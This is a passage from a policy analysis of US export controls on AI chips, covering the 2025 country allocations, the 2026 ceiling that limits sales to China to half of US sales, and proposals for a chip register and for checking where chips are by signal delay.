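The number of chips in each country could grow without limit as long as the company also bought enough for its other data centres. But scrapping chips at home would reduce the number allowed abroad. If the company scrapped 200,000 old chips in Texas, its total would fall to 800,000, and the 70,000 in Malaysia would rise from 7% to 8.75% of the total, although no chips had moved. The rule forbade the company to "transfer or install" more than 7%, so it's uncertain whether this would have breached the rule or only barred further shipments. BIS specified that it would measure compliance with the 50% limit on the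 dates of the companies' semi-annual reports, but it gave no measurement date for the 25% and 7% limits.

### Chips outside the country total

Under an exception for small buyers, each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS tracked the country total by adding up licensed TPP, so these chips would apparently not have counted toward it. Thirty unrelated buyers in one country, each using the full exception in a single year, would have received 807 million TPP, more than the country's three-year allocation.

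The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to forward the certificate to BIS within 30 days. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s. A seller could not see what other sellers had shipped, so it had to rely on the buyer's certificate. Only BIS could have added up the orders, and it would have received the paperwork for some of them after the chips had left.

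The country total also excluded chips held for manufacturing or storage, as long as a private company held them and did not use them to train models. Companies kept the required records of these chips themselves. To move a chip from a warehouse to a local data centre, the owner would have needed a separate authorisation. If that authorisation was a licence, the chip would presumably have been added to the country total at that point.

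### The attrition clause

In the explanatory preamble to the regulation, BIS wrote that chips which suffer attrition "due to factors such as loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" would no longer count toward a country's allocation. Under this approach, the count covers only chips in place. BIS put the same clause into the regulation for approved companies, in § 748.15, but not for countries. In the binding text on country allocations, § 742.6(b)(10), BIS calls them a "permitted cumulative installed base" but includes no provision for subtracting chips. BIS would instead measure progress by totalling the TPP licensed to each destination "cumulatively beginning in 2025".

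The preamble gives a third version on the page after the attrition clause, where it describes BIS's total as the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year".

Suppose BIS licenses 30,000 H100s for a country in 2025 and 19,898 in early 2026, which fills the allocation. That summer, owners resell 5,000 of the chips abroad. In the autumn they apply to import 5,000 new ones.

| Passage applied | What BIS counts | Count | Room left |
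|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition clause in the preamble | Licensed since 2025, minus attrition | 44,898 | 5,000 |
| § 742.6(b)(10) | Licensed since 2025 | 49,898 | 0 |
| Calendar-year sentence in the preamble | Licensed in 2026 | 19,898 | 30,000 |

BIS would approve the order under the attrition clause but refuse it under the regulation. Under the calendar-year sentence, it would approve six times as many chips, regardless of the resale. That sentence is probably loose drafting, because it would let a country receive 149,694 H100s over three years, while both the preamble and the regulation describe the 790 million TPP as the allowance for the entire period.

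The conflict between the attrition clause and § 742.6(b)(10) is harder to resolve. An applicant could argue that an "installed base" cannot include chips that have left the country, and that the preamble shows what BIS meant. But a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, and BIS could have written the clause into a regulation for countries, as it did for companies. Its planned public dashboard for tracking the allocations also had a column for "TPP licensed to date". BIS therefore seems more likely to have refused the application, though it might well have amended the text once a country reached its cap.

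The resale abroad would itself have needed authorisation. If BIS had licensed it to another capped country, the 5,000 chips would have counted against both countries' allowances under § 742.6(b)(10).

Both the attrition clause and § 742.6(b)(10) handle resale within a country poorly. The attrition clause does not require a resold or relocated chip to leave the country. Read literally, it would let owners sell 5,000 chips to another domestic firm and import 5,000 more, leaving 54,898 chips in a country with an allocation of 49,898. Officials would surely have resisted this reading. Under § 742.6(b)(10), a domestic resale needed a licence like any other transfer, and once the allocation was full, BIS would have reviewed the application under its policy of denial. An owner with surplus chips might then have been unable to sell them within the country, even though the sale would not have increased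 the country's computing power.

A similar question arises when a company changes status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a company, ABC, that first buys chips under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's total, and later gains a national approval with its own allowance, which does not. BIS did not specify whether the chips ABC had already bought would still count against the country. If ABC had bought 20,000, removing them from the country's total would have made room for 20,000 more.

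### Evidence of attrition

Approved companies had to report on their chips to BIS every 1 February and 1 August. Supplement no. 10 to part 748, which sets out the conditions of approval, required each report to include the types and quantities of chips bought, re-exported, transferred and installed for each facility. Companies also had to give their total computing power, including chips delivered but not yet installed, and "information about chip attrition" from the same five causes as in the attrition clause.

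The supplement does not define that information or require proof of it. A company did not have to give serial numbers for failed chips, a police report for stolen ones or a certificate of destruction for scrapped ones. If a company at its limit reported that 1,200 chips had failed and BIS accepted the report, the company could have imported 1,200 more, even if the old ones still worked. A separate provision required an inventory, with dates of receipt, by 15 January and 15 July. BIS could have learned how many chips were gone by comparing successive inventories, but not what had happened to them.

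Other conditions would have produced better evidence for some kinds of attrition:

- **Transit:** companies had to inspect and count chips on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.
- **Resale:** an approved company needed separate authorisation to transfer chips to a new owner, so BIS would have had its own record of the sale.
- **Relocation:** holders of a universal approval had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Applicants for a national approval had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the country, for instance from the time a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server.
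- **Disposal:** procedures for discarded chips had to be "verifiable" and ensure that the chips did not help anyone exceed a cap.

BIS would thus have had reasonably good records of chips being resold or moved between countries. For chips reported as lost, damaged or failed after installation, it would have relied mostly on the owner's account. It could check those accounts, since companies had to keep records for five years and allow on-site reviews, but a review months later might not establish whether a missing chip had failed or been sold.

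All these duties applied only to approved companies. The country allocations covered the chips of ordinary licence holders, whom the rule did not require to report attrition. BIS could have attached reporting conditions to individual licences, but without them it would have had no regular information for applying the attrition clause to a country. This may be why § 742.6(b)(10) counts licences, a total that BIS could calculate from its own files.

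### Criticism and defence

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). As the main seller of the capped chips, it had an obvious commercial interest. Several other prominent American technology firms objected that the rule held back US businesses without addressing the security problem, though Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that some AI companies publicly supported it. Supporters praised its limits on the spread of advanced AI to US adversaries, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

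US allies objected as well, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025). O'Melveny (2025) reports that when BIS withdrew the rule, it cited industry concerns that the restrictions were hampering American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. By then BIS was serving a new administration that wanted to promote chip exports, so its account is hardly neutral. But the text of the rule makes the diplomatic complaint plausible. It capped chip exports to Poland and Portugal but not to Germany and Spain. Supplement no. 10 also made national approvals depend on an arrangement between the host government and the US government, so a company that met every security condition could still have had to wait for the two governments to agree.

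The Bureau of Industry and Security had defended the allocations as large enough for ordinary use. It argued that buyers in capped countries could still develop any model "short of the frontier", meaning less advanced than the leading models of the day, and that the rule put no new restriction on using advanced models over the internet. It also argued that publishing limits three years ahead would give companies predictability, and that slower diffusion of chips and models would give governments time to study the risks of each generation before the largest clusters spread.

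Whether the country allocation kept buyers behind the frontier depends on how fast the frontier advanced. A single cluster of 49,898 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for BIS's controls on model weights, in about 59 days. A buyer who assembled a country's whole allocation could therefore train a model that BIS considered sensitive. BIS was counting on leading developers to move well beyond that level by 2027, and it may also have expected many separate buyers to share each country's chips.

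### Withdrawal and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. The allocations still remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

During that time the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that set no uniform total for each country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, describes licensing tiers based on planned computing capacity. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a quick review. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed prior authorisation and had to accept on-site inspections. An organisation planning 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would have needed assurances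 from that country's government and had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-buyer exception and the approvals for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. In the new rule, BIS wrote that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. The old rule's accounting was therefore never tested in practice, and BIS never had to rule on a claim that chips had failed or decide whether a country that had used its full allocation could replace chips it had resold.

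## The 2026 US ceiling on sales to China as a share of US sales

The 2025 framework set country allocations in advance and gave China none. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 allows limited sales to China and ties the limit to American purchases of the same chip. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

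### The formula

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to supply evidence that, for the product in its application:

E ≤ 0.5 × U

E is the total TPP exported to China and Macau. U is the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application. The ceiling limits the ratio of E to U, and both are gross counts.

This formula limits a chip's sales to China to half its US sales, so a chip made only for China gets no allowance. The H20 is slow enough to qualify, but its limit is zero if American customers have bought none.

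The Bureau of Industry and Security gives start and end dates for U but not for E. The word "aggregate" suggests that E includes earlier exports as well as those in the new application. Otherwise an exporter could apply for the full amount twice and pass both times.

The preamble and the regulation also use different units. In the preamble, BIS compares the amount of "product shipped" to each country, while the regulation compares aggregate TPP. If every unit of a product has the same TPP, the result is identical, because the TPP cancels out:

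n(China) × TPP ≤ 0.5 × n(US) × TPP, so n(China) ≤ 0.5 × n(US)

Whether the ceiling counts chips or TPP matters only if one product comes in versions of different speeds. The H100, which also falls below both thresholds, comes in an SXM version (TPP 15,832) and a PCIe version (TPP 12,104). If US customers had bought 10,000 of each, counting chips would let China have 10,000 H100s, all of them the faster SXM version. Counting TPP would allow a total of 139.68 million, or 8,822 of the SXM version. But the regulation identifies a commodity by its TPP, memory bandwidth and three other specifications, which makes the two versions separate products. China could then receive 5,000 of each. This is probably the best reading, and under it both ways of counting give the same limit.

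An exporter who can't meet the 50% test may still apply, but BIS starts from a presumption of denial. CNAS regards the rule as a statement of current policy, not a hard constraint, because the administration can approve exports above the limit or change the rule.

### Estimates of the ceiling

BIS did not publish a number for the H200. CNAS calculated one from the total number sold, the share that went to US customers, and the 50% limit:

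2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

The 85% figure is a rough proxy, because CNAS did not have sales records showing where H200s went. It used Epoch AI's estimate that, in early 2025, the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI supercomputing power and other countries outside China had 11.5%. The US share of the non-Chinese total is therefore 86.6%, which CNAS rounded to about 85%. Epoch's estimate covers all kinds of chips, and the H200 had then been in commercial use for less than a year. Each percentage point in the share changes the ceiling by 10,000 chips, so a share of 70% would give a ceiling of 700,000.

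McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the ceiling at around one million H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts it at about 890,000 for the H200 and MI325X together. CNAS reaches the same figure for the two chips, measured in H200 equivalents. McGuire's estimate is higher entirely because he assumes that all two million H200s went to the United States.

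CNAS estimates that the total would be much larger, at 2.3 million H200 equivalents, if BIS also approved the H100 and other chips below the thresholds. But the 25% tariff that accompanied the rule applies only to the H200 and MI325X, and both CNAS and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* take this as a sign that the government will approve only those two.

Even 850,000 chips would be a large transfer, with a combined TPP of about 13.5 billion, seventeen times what the 2025 framework allocated to a country such as India for three years. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, though it warned that the forecasts behind this figure were very uncertain. McGuire calculates that a million H200s would raise the computing power China installs that year by 250%, which implies domestic output equivalent to about 400,000 H200s, close to the CNAS figure.

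### Resold, returned and cancelled chips

The rule has no provisions for chips that buyers resell or return. BIS issued it without a public comment period, as export control law allows, so exporters could not formally raise such questions beforehand.

The answers can change the ceiling considerably. CNAS's figures imply that sellers shipped 1.7 million H200s to US customers. The table shows how the ceiling changes if 10% of these, or 170,000 chips, are later resold or returned.

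| Event in the United States | Ceiling on the reading closest to the text | Ceiling on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Owners resell 170,000 chips abroad | 850,000 (chips still count) | 765,000 (BIS subtracts them) |
| Buyers return 170,000 chips for a refund | 850,000 (chips still count) | 765,000 (BIS subtracts them) |
| Sellers replace 170,000 returned chips with new ones | 935,000 (old and new chips count) | 850,000 (only one of each pair counts) |

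The regulation's wording supports the 850,000 figure for resold chips. It counts TPP "shipped to customers in the United States for end-use in the United States". If a data centre in Ohio buys a chip for its own use and sells it to a Canadian firm three years later, the original shipment still fits that description. The argument for 765,000 is inferred from BIS's aim of keeping China's computing capability below America's, because chips in Canada do little to serve that aim. The wording excludes a chip that the first buyer always meant to send abroad, but BIS would need evidence of that intention.

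If the owners instead resold the 170,000 chips to Chinese firms under licence, the chips would remain in the US total and keep the ceiling at 850,000, but they would also use up 170,000 of it. Nvidia could then export only 680,000 new chips.

How to count returned chips is less clear. Exporters must report the "total number of units" shipped to commercial customers in the United States. A repaired chip that goes back to its owner is still one unit, so it should presumably count once. A new replacement is a different unit, so a literal count includes both it and the faulty chip. Replacements for faulty chips in the United States would then raise China's ceiling by 85,000. BIS probably did not intend this, but the regulation does not provide for subtracting the faulty chips.

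The literal count disadvantages Chinese buyers. If they received all 850,000 chips and sent 85,000 back as faulty, the returned chips would still count as exported, so replacements would take the total to 935,000 and exceed the limit. BIS could avoid this by subtracting returns from both the Chinese and US counts, but that too is an inference.

A licensed order that is cancelled before the chips leave the United States adds nothing to E, because the formula counts exports. But BIS has to reserve allowance for the order while the licence remains valid, and the regulation does not specify when an exporter can reuse that allowance after a cancellation.

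A shipment that Chinese customs officers turn away is harder to classify. The chips have left the United States for China, so on a literal reading they probably count as exports even if they come straight back. CNAS reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents in January 2026 that H200s were not allowed into the country, so this could well happen.

### Several exporters of the same chip

Nvidia may not be the only exporter of H200s, since server makers and distributors can also apply to export them. Each company knows its own sales much better than its competitors'. The regulation puts the burden of proof on "the applicant" but does not limit either total to the applicant's own shipments, so the wording favours one ceiling per product, shared by all its exporters.

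With a shared ceiling, each exporter needs to know what the others have shipped. If three firms each plan to send 300,000 H200s to China and compare only their own exports with the limit of 850,000, all three pass, even though together they would ship 900,000.

The firms could instead compare their own exports with their own US sales. If they had sold 1,000,000, 500,000 and 200,000 chips in the United States, their limits would be 500,000, 250,000 and 100,000, which add up to 850,000. This method is an inference from the practical problem, and it fails if two firms count the same chip. Suppose Nvidia reports 1.7 million US shipments, including a million to American server makers. The server makers then report the same million when they sell the finished servers to data centres. The apparent US total becomes 2.7 million, and the ceiling rises to 1.35 million.

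BIS is the only party that sees every application, so it would have to keep the shared total and remove the duplicates. It has committed to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not mention a common ledger or any way for an exporter to check how much allowance remains.

### The laboratory test

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, external connection speed and in-package memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

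The laboratory may test only a sample of each batch, so confidence in the result depends on the sample's size and how the laboratory selects it. A good sample should reveal that a consignment labelled as H200s is mostly faster B200s, but it is much less likely to reveal a handful of B200s among thousands of H200s.

The certificate is also weak evidence of quantity. A laboratory that tests 50 chips from a batch of 5,000 learns how fast those 50 are, but the rule does not require it to count the other 4,950 or record their serial numbers. The test provides no evidence about U, because the laboratory never sees the chips that went to American customers.

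The test could still help with counting, since every lawful shipment must go through it. If each certificate gave the batch size and serial numbers, BIS could add up the batches and compare the total with exporters' figures for E. The tariff may already produce a better count. According to CNAS, H200s bound for China enter the United States for testing, and the government collects the 25% as an import duty before the chips leave again. Customs officers need to know how much is in a consignment to charge the right duty, so their records could serve as an independent check.

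### The government's reasons and the criticism

President Trump said in December that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to China under conditions that protected national security, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The January rule put that decision into regulation. BIS presented the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and argued that the new conditions would make exports more transparent. It did not estimate how many chips China could buy or what Chinese developers could do with them.

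Supporters outside government argued the case more fully. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that the earlier ban suited Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they are slower. It adds that Nvidia has since surpassed the H200's generation, so selling the chip does not give away America's main advantage.

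The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, disagreed before BIS issued the rule. Its paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that the exports would add to China's supply of advanced computing power and probably do little to slow the country's chip industry. The estimates of Chinese output support the first point. If China can make only about 400,000 H200 equivalents a year, even half the permitted imports would double what it could install in 2026.

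McGuire mainly objects that the rule is incoherent, because exporters would struggle to certify credibly that American supply will not be harmed. The H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide. CNAS notes that SK Hynix, the largest supplier, had sold its entire 2026 output, and that the H200 shares manufacturing and packaging lines with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. McGuire concludes that a strict reading would block most or all sales, while a loose one would address none of the concerns behind the controls.

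The Institute for Progress points out that BIS also gave no method for deciding whether a sale diverts supply. The think tank proposed one, under which diversion occurs when, for example, Chinese orders reduce the stock that American customers would otherwise have bought. Without an agreed test, there is no clear way to settle a dispute between an exporter who signs the certification in good faith and a critic who calls it false. McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove an exporter knew its certification was false.

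These objections apply less to the 50% ceiling than to the rule's other conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H200 licensing requirements difficult to audit and enforce, which is plainly true of a promise about who will use a chip inside China. The ceiling depends on shipments by American sellers, which keep invoices and delivery records that BIS can inspect. With clear rules on returns and a common total for all exporters, the ceiling could be one of the easier conditions to enforce.

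The more serious criticism of the ceiling is that a percentage that seems modest can allow a very large number of chips. McGuire finds that the same 50% ceiling, applied to the GB300, a Blackwell product, could allow 2.5 million units into China in 2027. He estimates that this would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000%. The January rule does not permit these sales because the GB300 is too fast to qualify, but a future administration could permit them by raising the two thresholds and leaving the ceiling at 50%.

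### Licences and shipments so far

Demand looked strong at first. McGuire cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s, more than twice CNAS's estimate of the ceiling. IAPS notes that Nvidia was going ahead with production for Chinese customers. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes BIS as approving licences for the H200 and MI325X case by case.

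Licensed chips have not necessarily been delivered, however, and a US official reportedly called the trade "minimal" in July 2026. Chinese policy may explain much of this. Besides the instructions to customs agents, CNAS reports that Chinese authorities told technology companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary", while discussing exemptions for universities and research. If sales have stayed roughly that low, the 50% limit has not yet constrained anyone, and Chinese policy has restricted imports more than the US ceiling has.

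The ceiling probably survived the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with existing controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the agency meant to keep the shipment controls. National Law Review's detailed list of the changes includes none to the 50% limit. Some doubt remains because the January review policy is in § 742.6(b)(10), the same paragraph as the 2025 country allocations that BIS repealed.

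The November rule may also require a second licence for the same chips. According to National Law Review's summary, its threshold of 12 million TPP applies to data centres "anywhere in the world". Read literally, that includes a cloud provider in Shanghai with 758 H200s serving Chinese customers. BIS also reviews those applications case by case, so it could still refuse an exporter within the 50% ceiling because of the data centre's size.

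## Keeping a register of chips and their movements

The 2025 country allocations counted licences, and the 2026 ceiling on sales to China relies on totals that exporters supply. Neither rule came with a register of individual chips, which would record each chip's holder and location and every change to either. With a register, officials could check whether a chip that its owner reports as resold was ever counted, and whether two exporters had reported the same sale. They could also tell an exporter how much of a shared ceiling remains without disclosing its competitors' sales.

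### What the register identifies

Chips travel inside larger products, so a register has to record several levels. In an eight-chip server, each chip module, the board and the server have their own serial numbers. The register would list the eight chips as parts of the board, the board as part of the server, and the server as located at a particular site. If a technician replaces a faulty module, only the link between that module and the board changes.

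A register of servers alone would need far fewer entries. But an owner could sell the modules and keep the server, and the register would still show eight chips.

The simplest identifier is the printed serial number. A customs officer can scan it without powering on the chip, so it works for chips that are in crates or broken. But it is weak proof of identity, because anyone can copy a label or move it to another unit.

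An identity key is harder to fake. The maker stores a secret key inside the chip during manufacture and gives the register a matching public key. A check then takes three steps:

1. The register's server sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The server verifies the signature with the public key.

The number changes every time, so an old reply can't be recorded and reused. A different chip with a copied label also fails the test. But the test works only if the chip is running and connected, and someone who extracted the key could answer for a chip that was somewhere else. A register would therefore need both identifiers, with printed numbers for chips in transit or storage and keys for chips in use.

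Nvidia already offers software that does part of this work. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on a customer's servers and sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's authenticity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200, the main chip under the 2026 ceiling, is a Hopper chip, so the program offers weaker proof of its identity.

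### Events and balances

Each holder's balance is the number of chips it must account for. A country's balance is the sum of the balances of all holders there. The table shows how each event involving one chip would change these balances.

| Event | Who reports it | Sender's or holder's balance | Receiver's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Maker | +1 | None |
| Shipped | Sender | No change, marked "in transit" | No change |
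| Arrived | Receiver | −1 | +1 |
| Installed | Holder | No change, marked "in use" | None |
| Moved between the holder's own sites | Holder | No change, new location | None |
| Returned to the maker | Owner, then maker | −1 when the maker confirms receipt | +1 |
| Sold without moving | Seller and buyer | −1 when the buyer confirms | +1 |
| Lost | Holder | No change until officials accept the report | None |
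| Destroyed | Holder, with proof | −1 when officials accept the proof | None |

If a company moves a chip to its own site in another country, the company's balance stays the same but both countries' balances change, so the register should treat the move as a shipment and an arrival.

A lower balance may restore allowance under a net count, but never under a gross count. The same register can serve either rule if it keeps the whole history, not just the current balance, so nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If a clerk records 100 arrivals instead of 10, the correction should be a new entry of −90 with a name and a date.

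### Two-sided entry

With two-sided entry, a sender gets credit for a departure only when someone else records the arrival. If a distributor in Singapore ships 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia and the data centre confirms 960, the distributor gets credit for 960.

| Stage | Distributor | Data centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| In transit | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
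| After 960 confirmed arrivals | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The distributor is still responsible for 40 chips. If it had received credit on dispatch, its balance would have dropped to zero and the data centre's would have risen to 960, leaving 40 chips on nobody's account.

The serial numbers show which chips are missing, and the record of which server each chip belongs to may suggest why. If 40 of 1,000 chips are missing and all 40 belong to the same five eight-chip servers, someone has probably mislaid or stolen whole machines. The data centre would have to explain the loss if the distributor has a delivery note for all 125 servers, but the carrier would have to explain it if it signed for 125 and delivered 120.

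The rule needs a deadline, or the 40 chips could stay "in transit" for years. The 2025 framework gave approved companies 30 days to report thefts and losses in transit, which seems a reasonable model. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 40 chips should stay in Singapore's total. Officials should also reserve 40 chips of Malaysia's allowance, since the missing chips may still arrive.

Requiring both the seller and the buyer to record each transfer exposes disagreements between them but doesn't help if they collude. If a data centre confirms receiving 1,000 chips but lets a smuggler take 40 of them, the two records match and the register is wrong. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the sale, such as a location check or an inspector's count.

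### The opening balance

Millions of chips would already be in use when a register began, and the companies that made and sold them hold much of the information it would need. A chipmaker should know the serial number, model and first buyer of each unit. Server makers should know which modules they put in which machines, and distributors should know the next buyer. Cloud companies need inventories of their own equipment to maintain it. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for a US bill on tracking exported chips, the Congressional Budget Office expects that companies would have the information officials request "readily available".

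The hard part is joining these records. Suppose makers' files show that 10,000 chips went to a country, and owners there declare 9,300. The totals differ by 700, but when officials compare serial numbers, they find only 9,200 of the declared chips in the makers' files for that country. The other 100 came in by an unrecorded route, so 800 of the 10,000 chips are missing.

Officials could open the register with 9,300 confirmed chips and 800 unresolved ones. A cautious count would include all 10,100 until owners or sellers accounted for the 800. Counting only confirmed chips would be risky, because owners could then acquire more chips under the ceiling by declaring fewer.

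The register is most likely to have gaps when chips are resold. A maker records only the sale to its own customer, and a small company that bought ten used servers may not know the register exists. Warranty and repair records could help trace some of these chips, since owners of faulty units have a reason to contact the maker.

### Who would keep the register

Policy papers have suggested both national and international registers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out how governments could check compliance with rules on large training runs, either at home or under a treaty. The plan includes monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can amass many untracked chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed an international registry to which makers, sellers and resellers would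 report transfers.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposes adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. This version would allow the US Commerce Department to keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current end user of each. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export.

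The record would be optional, because the amendment says the department "may" keep it. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, correctly points this out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects to it, because the records would help with enforcement now and could help governments verify a treaty later. The amendment also lists only a location and a current user, so the department would have to add serial numbers, past holders and two-sided entry through regulations.

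The amendment would also not impose requirements on chips in the United States, so this register could help with only the Chinese side of the 2026 ratio.

Nvidia is building something close to a private register. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The tool is meant to show which chips a provider has, and where they are, during Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

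Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, because it may have to stop supplying a customer it reports for diversion.

If one supplier country sets the ceiling, the work is probably best divided. That country's government would keep the balances, makers would confirm the chips' identities, and importing countries would confirm arrivals and departures. A mutual limit between states would need an international body or matching national registers, since neither side would likely accept a record that only the other could edit.

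### How location checks work

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and at least 17 even by a radio link at the speed of light.

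An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A reply after 40 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Singapore. Without the identity key, another machine near the server could answer on the chip's behalf.

The method is much better at ruling out China than at separating neighbouring countries. A circle with a 500-kilometre radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. More servers would narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside every circle. But Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are so close that their reply times differ by a fraction of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can exceed that. If each country had its own ceiling, officials would need site visits or other records to assign chips near the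 border to the right country.

A successful check shows that a particular chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment. It does not identify the person using the chip, who may be a remote customer in another country. A chip that does not respond might be broken, stored, disconnected or smuggled. Its owner could have a fixed time to restore contact, after which the register would list the chip as unresolved but still count it in the balance.

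Deployment of location tracking has begun, but there is little public evidence of its accuracy. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as using server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Nvidia has told Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not given a timetable for the new requirement or explained exactly how locations will be checked during audits.

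### Objections from chipmakers

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is thin evidence, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The tool that Nvidia now requires is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, though not that it would withstand an owner determined to deceive it.

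Cost seems to be a lesser obstacle. Nvidia provides its tool for free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, concluded in September 2026 that timing checks were the cheapest of the bill's options.

The security objection is more serious. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that secret access routes and remote shutdown switches in chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. A timing check needs neither. Under its June text, the bill also cannot be read as an instruction to require shutdown switches, location-based disabling or physical changes to the hardware. Reber's objection would apply more strongly to the next bill Foster plans, which would require each advanced chip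 to verify a licence before connecting.

Even a simple location check adds software that attackers could target, and operating data might reveal something about a customer's work. A narrower design would send only the signed reply, with no data about the chip's workload. Letting an independent organisation run the servers could also reassure customers who do not want to report to Nvidia or the US government.

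Some opponents expect buyers to leave anyway. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

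The satellite example shows that export rules can drive customers away, but those rules were much more burdensome than a location check. The Huawei figures are weak evidence about tracking because they come from a market where both American and Chinese policy already restrict purchases of Nvidia's chips. More useful evidence would come from buyers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, who can choose between suppliers and may soon have to accept tracking.

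### The Chip Security Act

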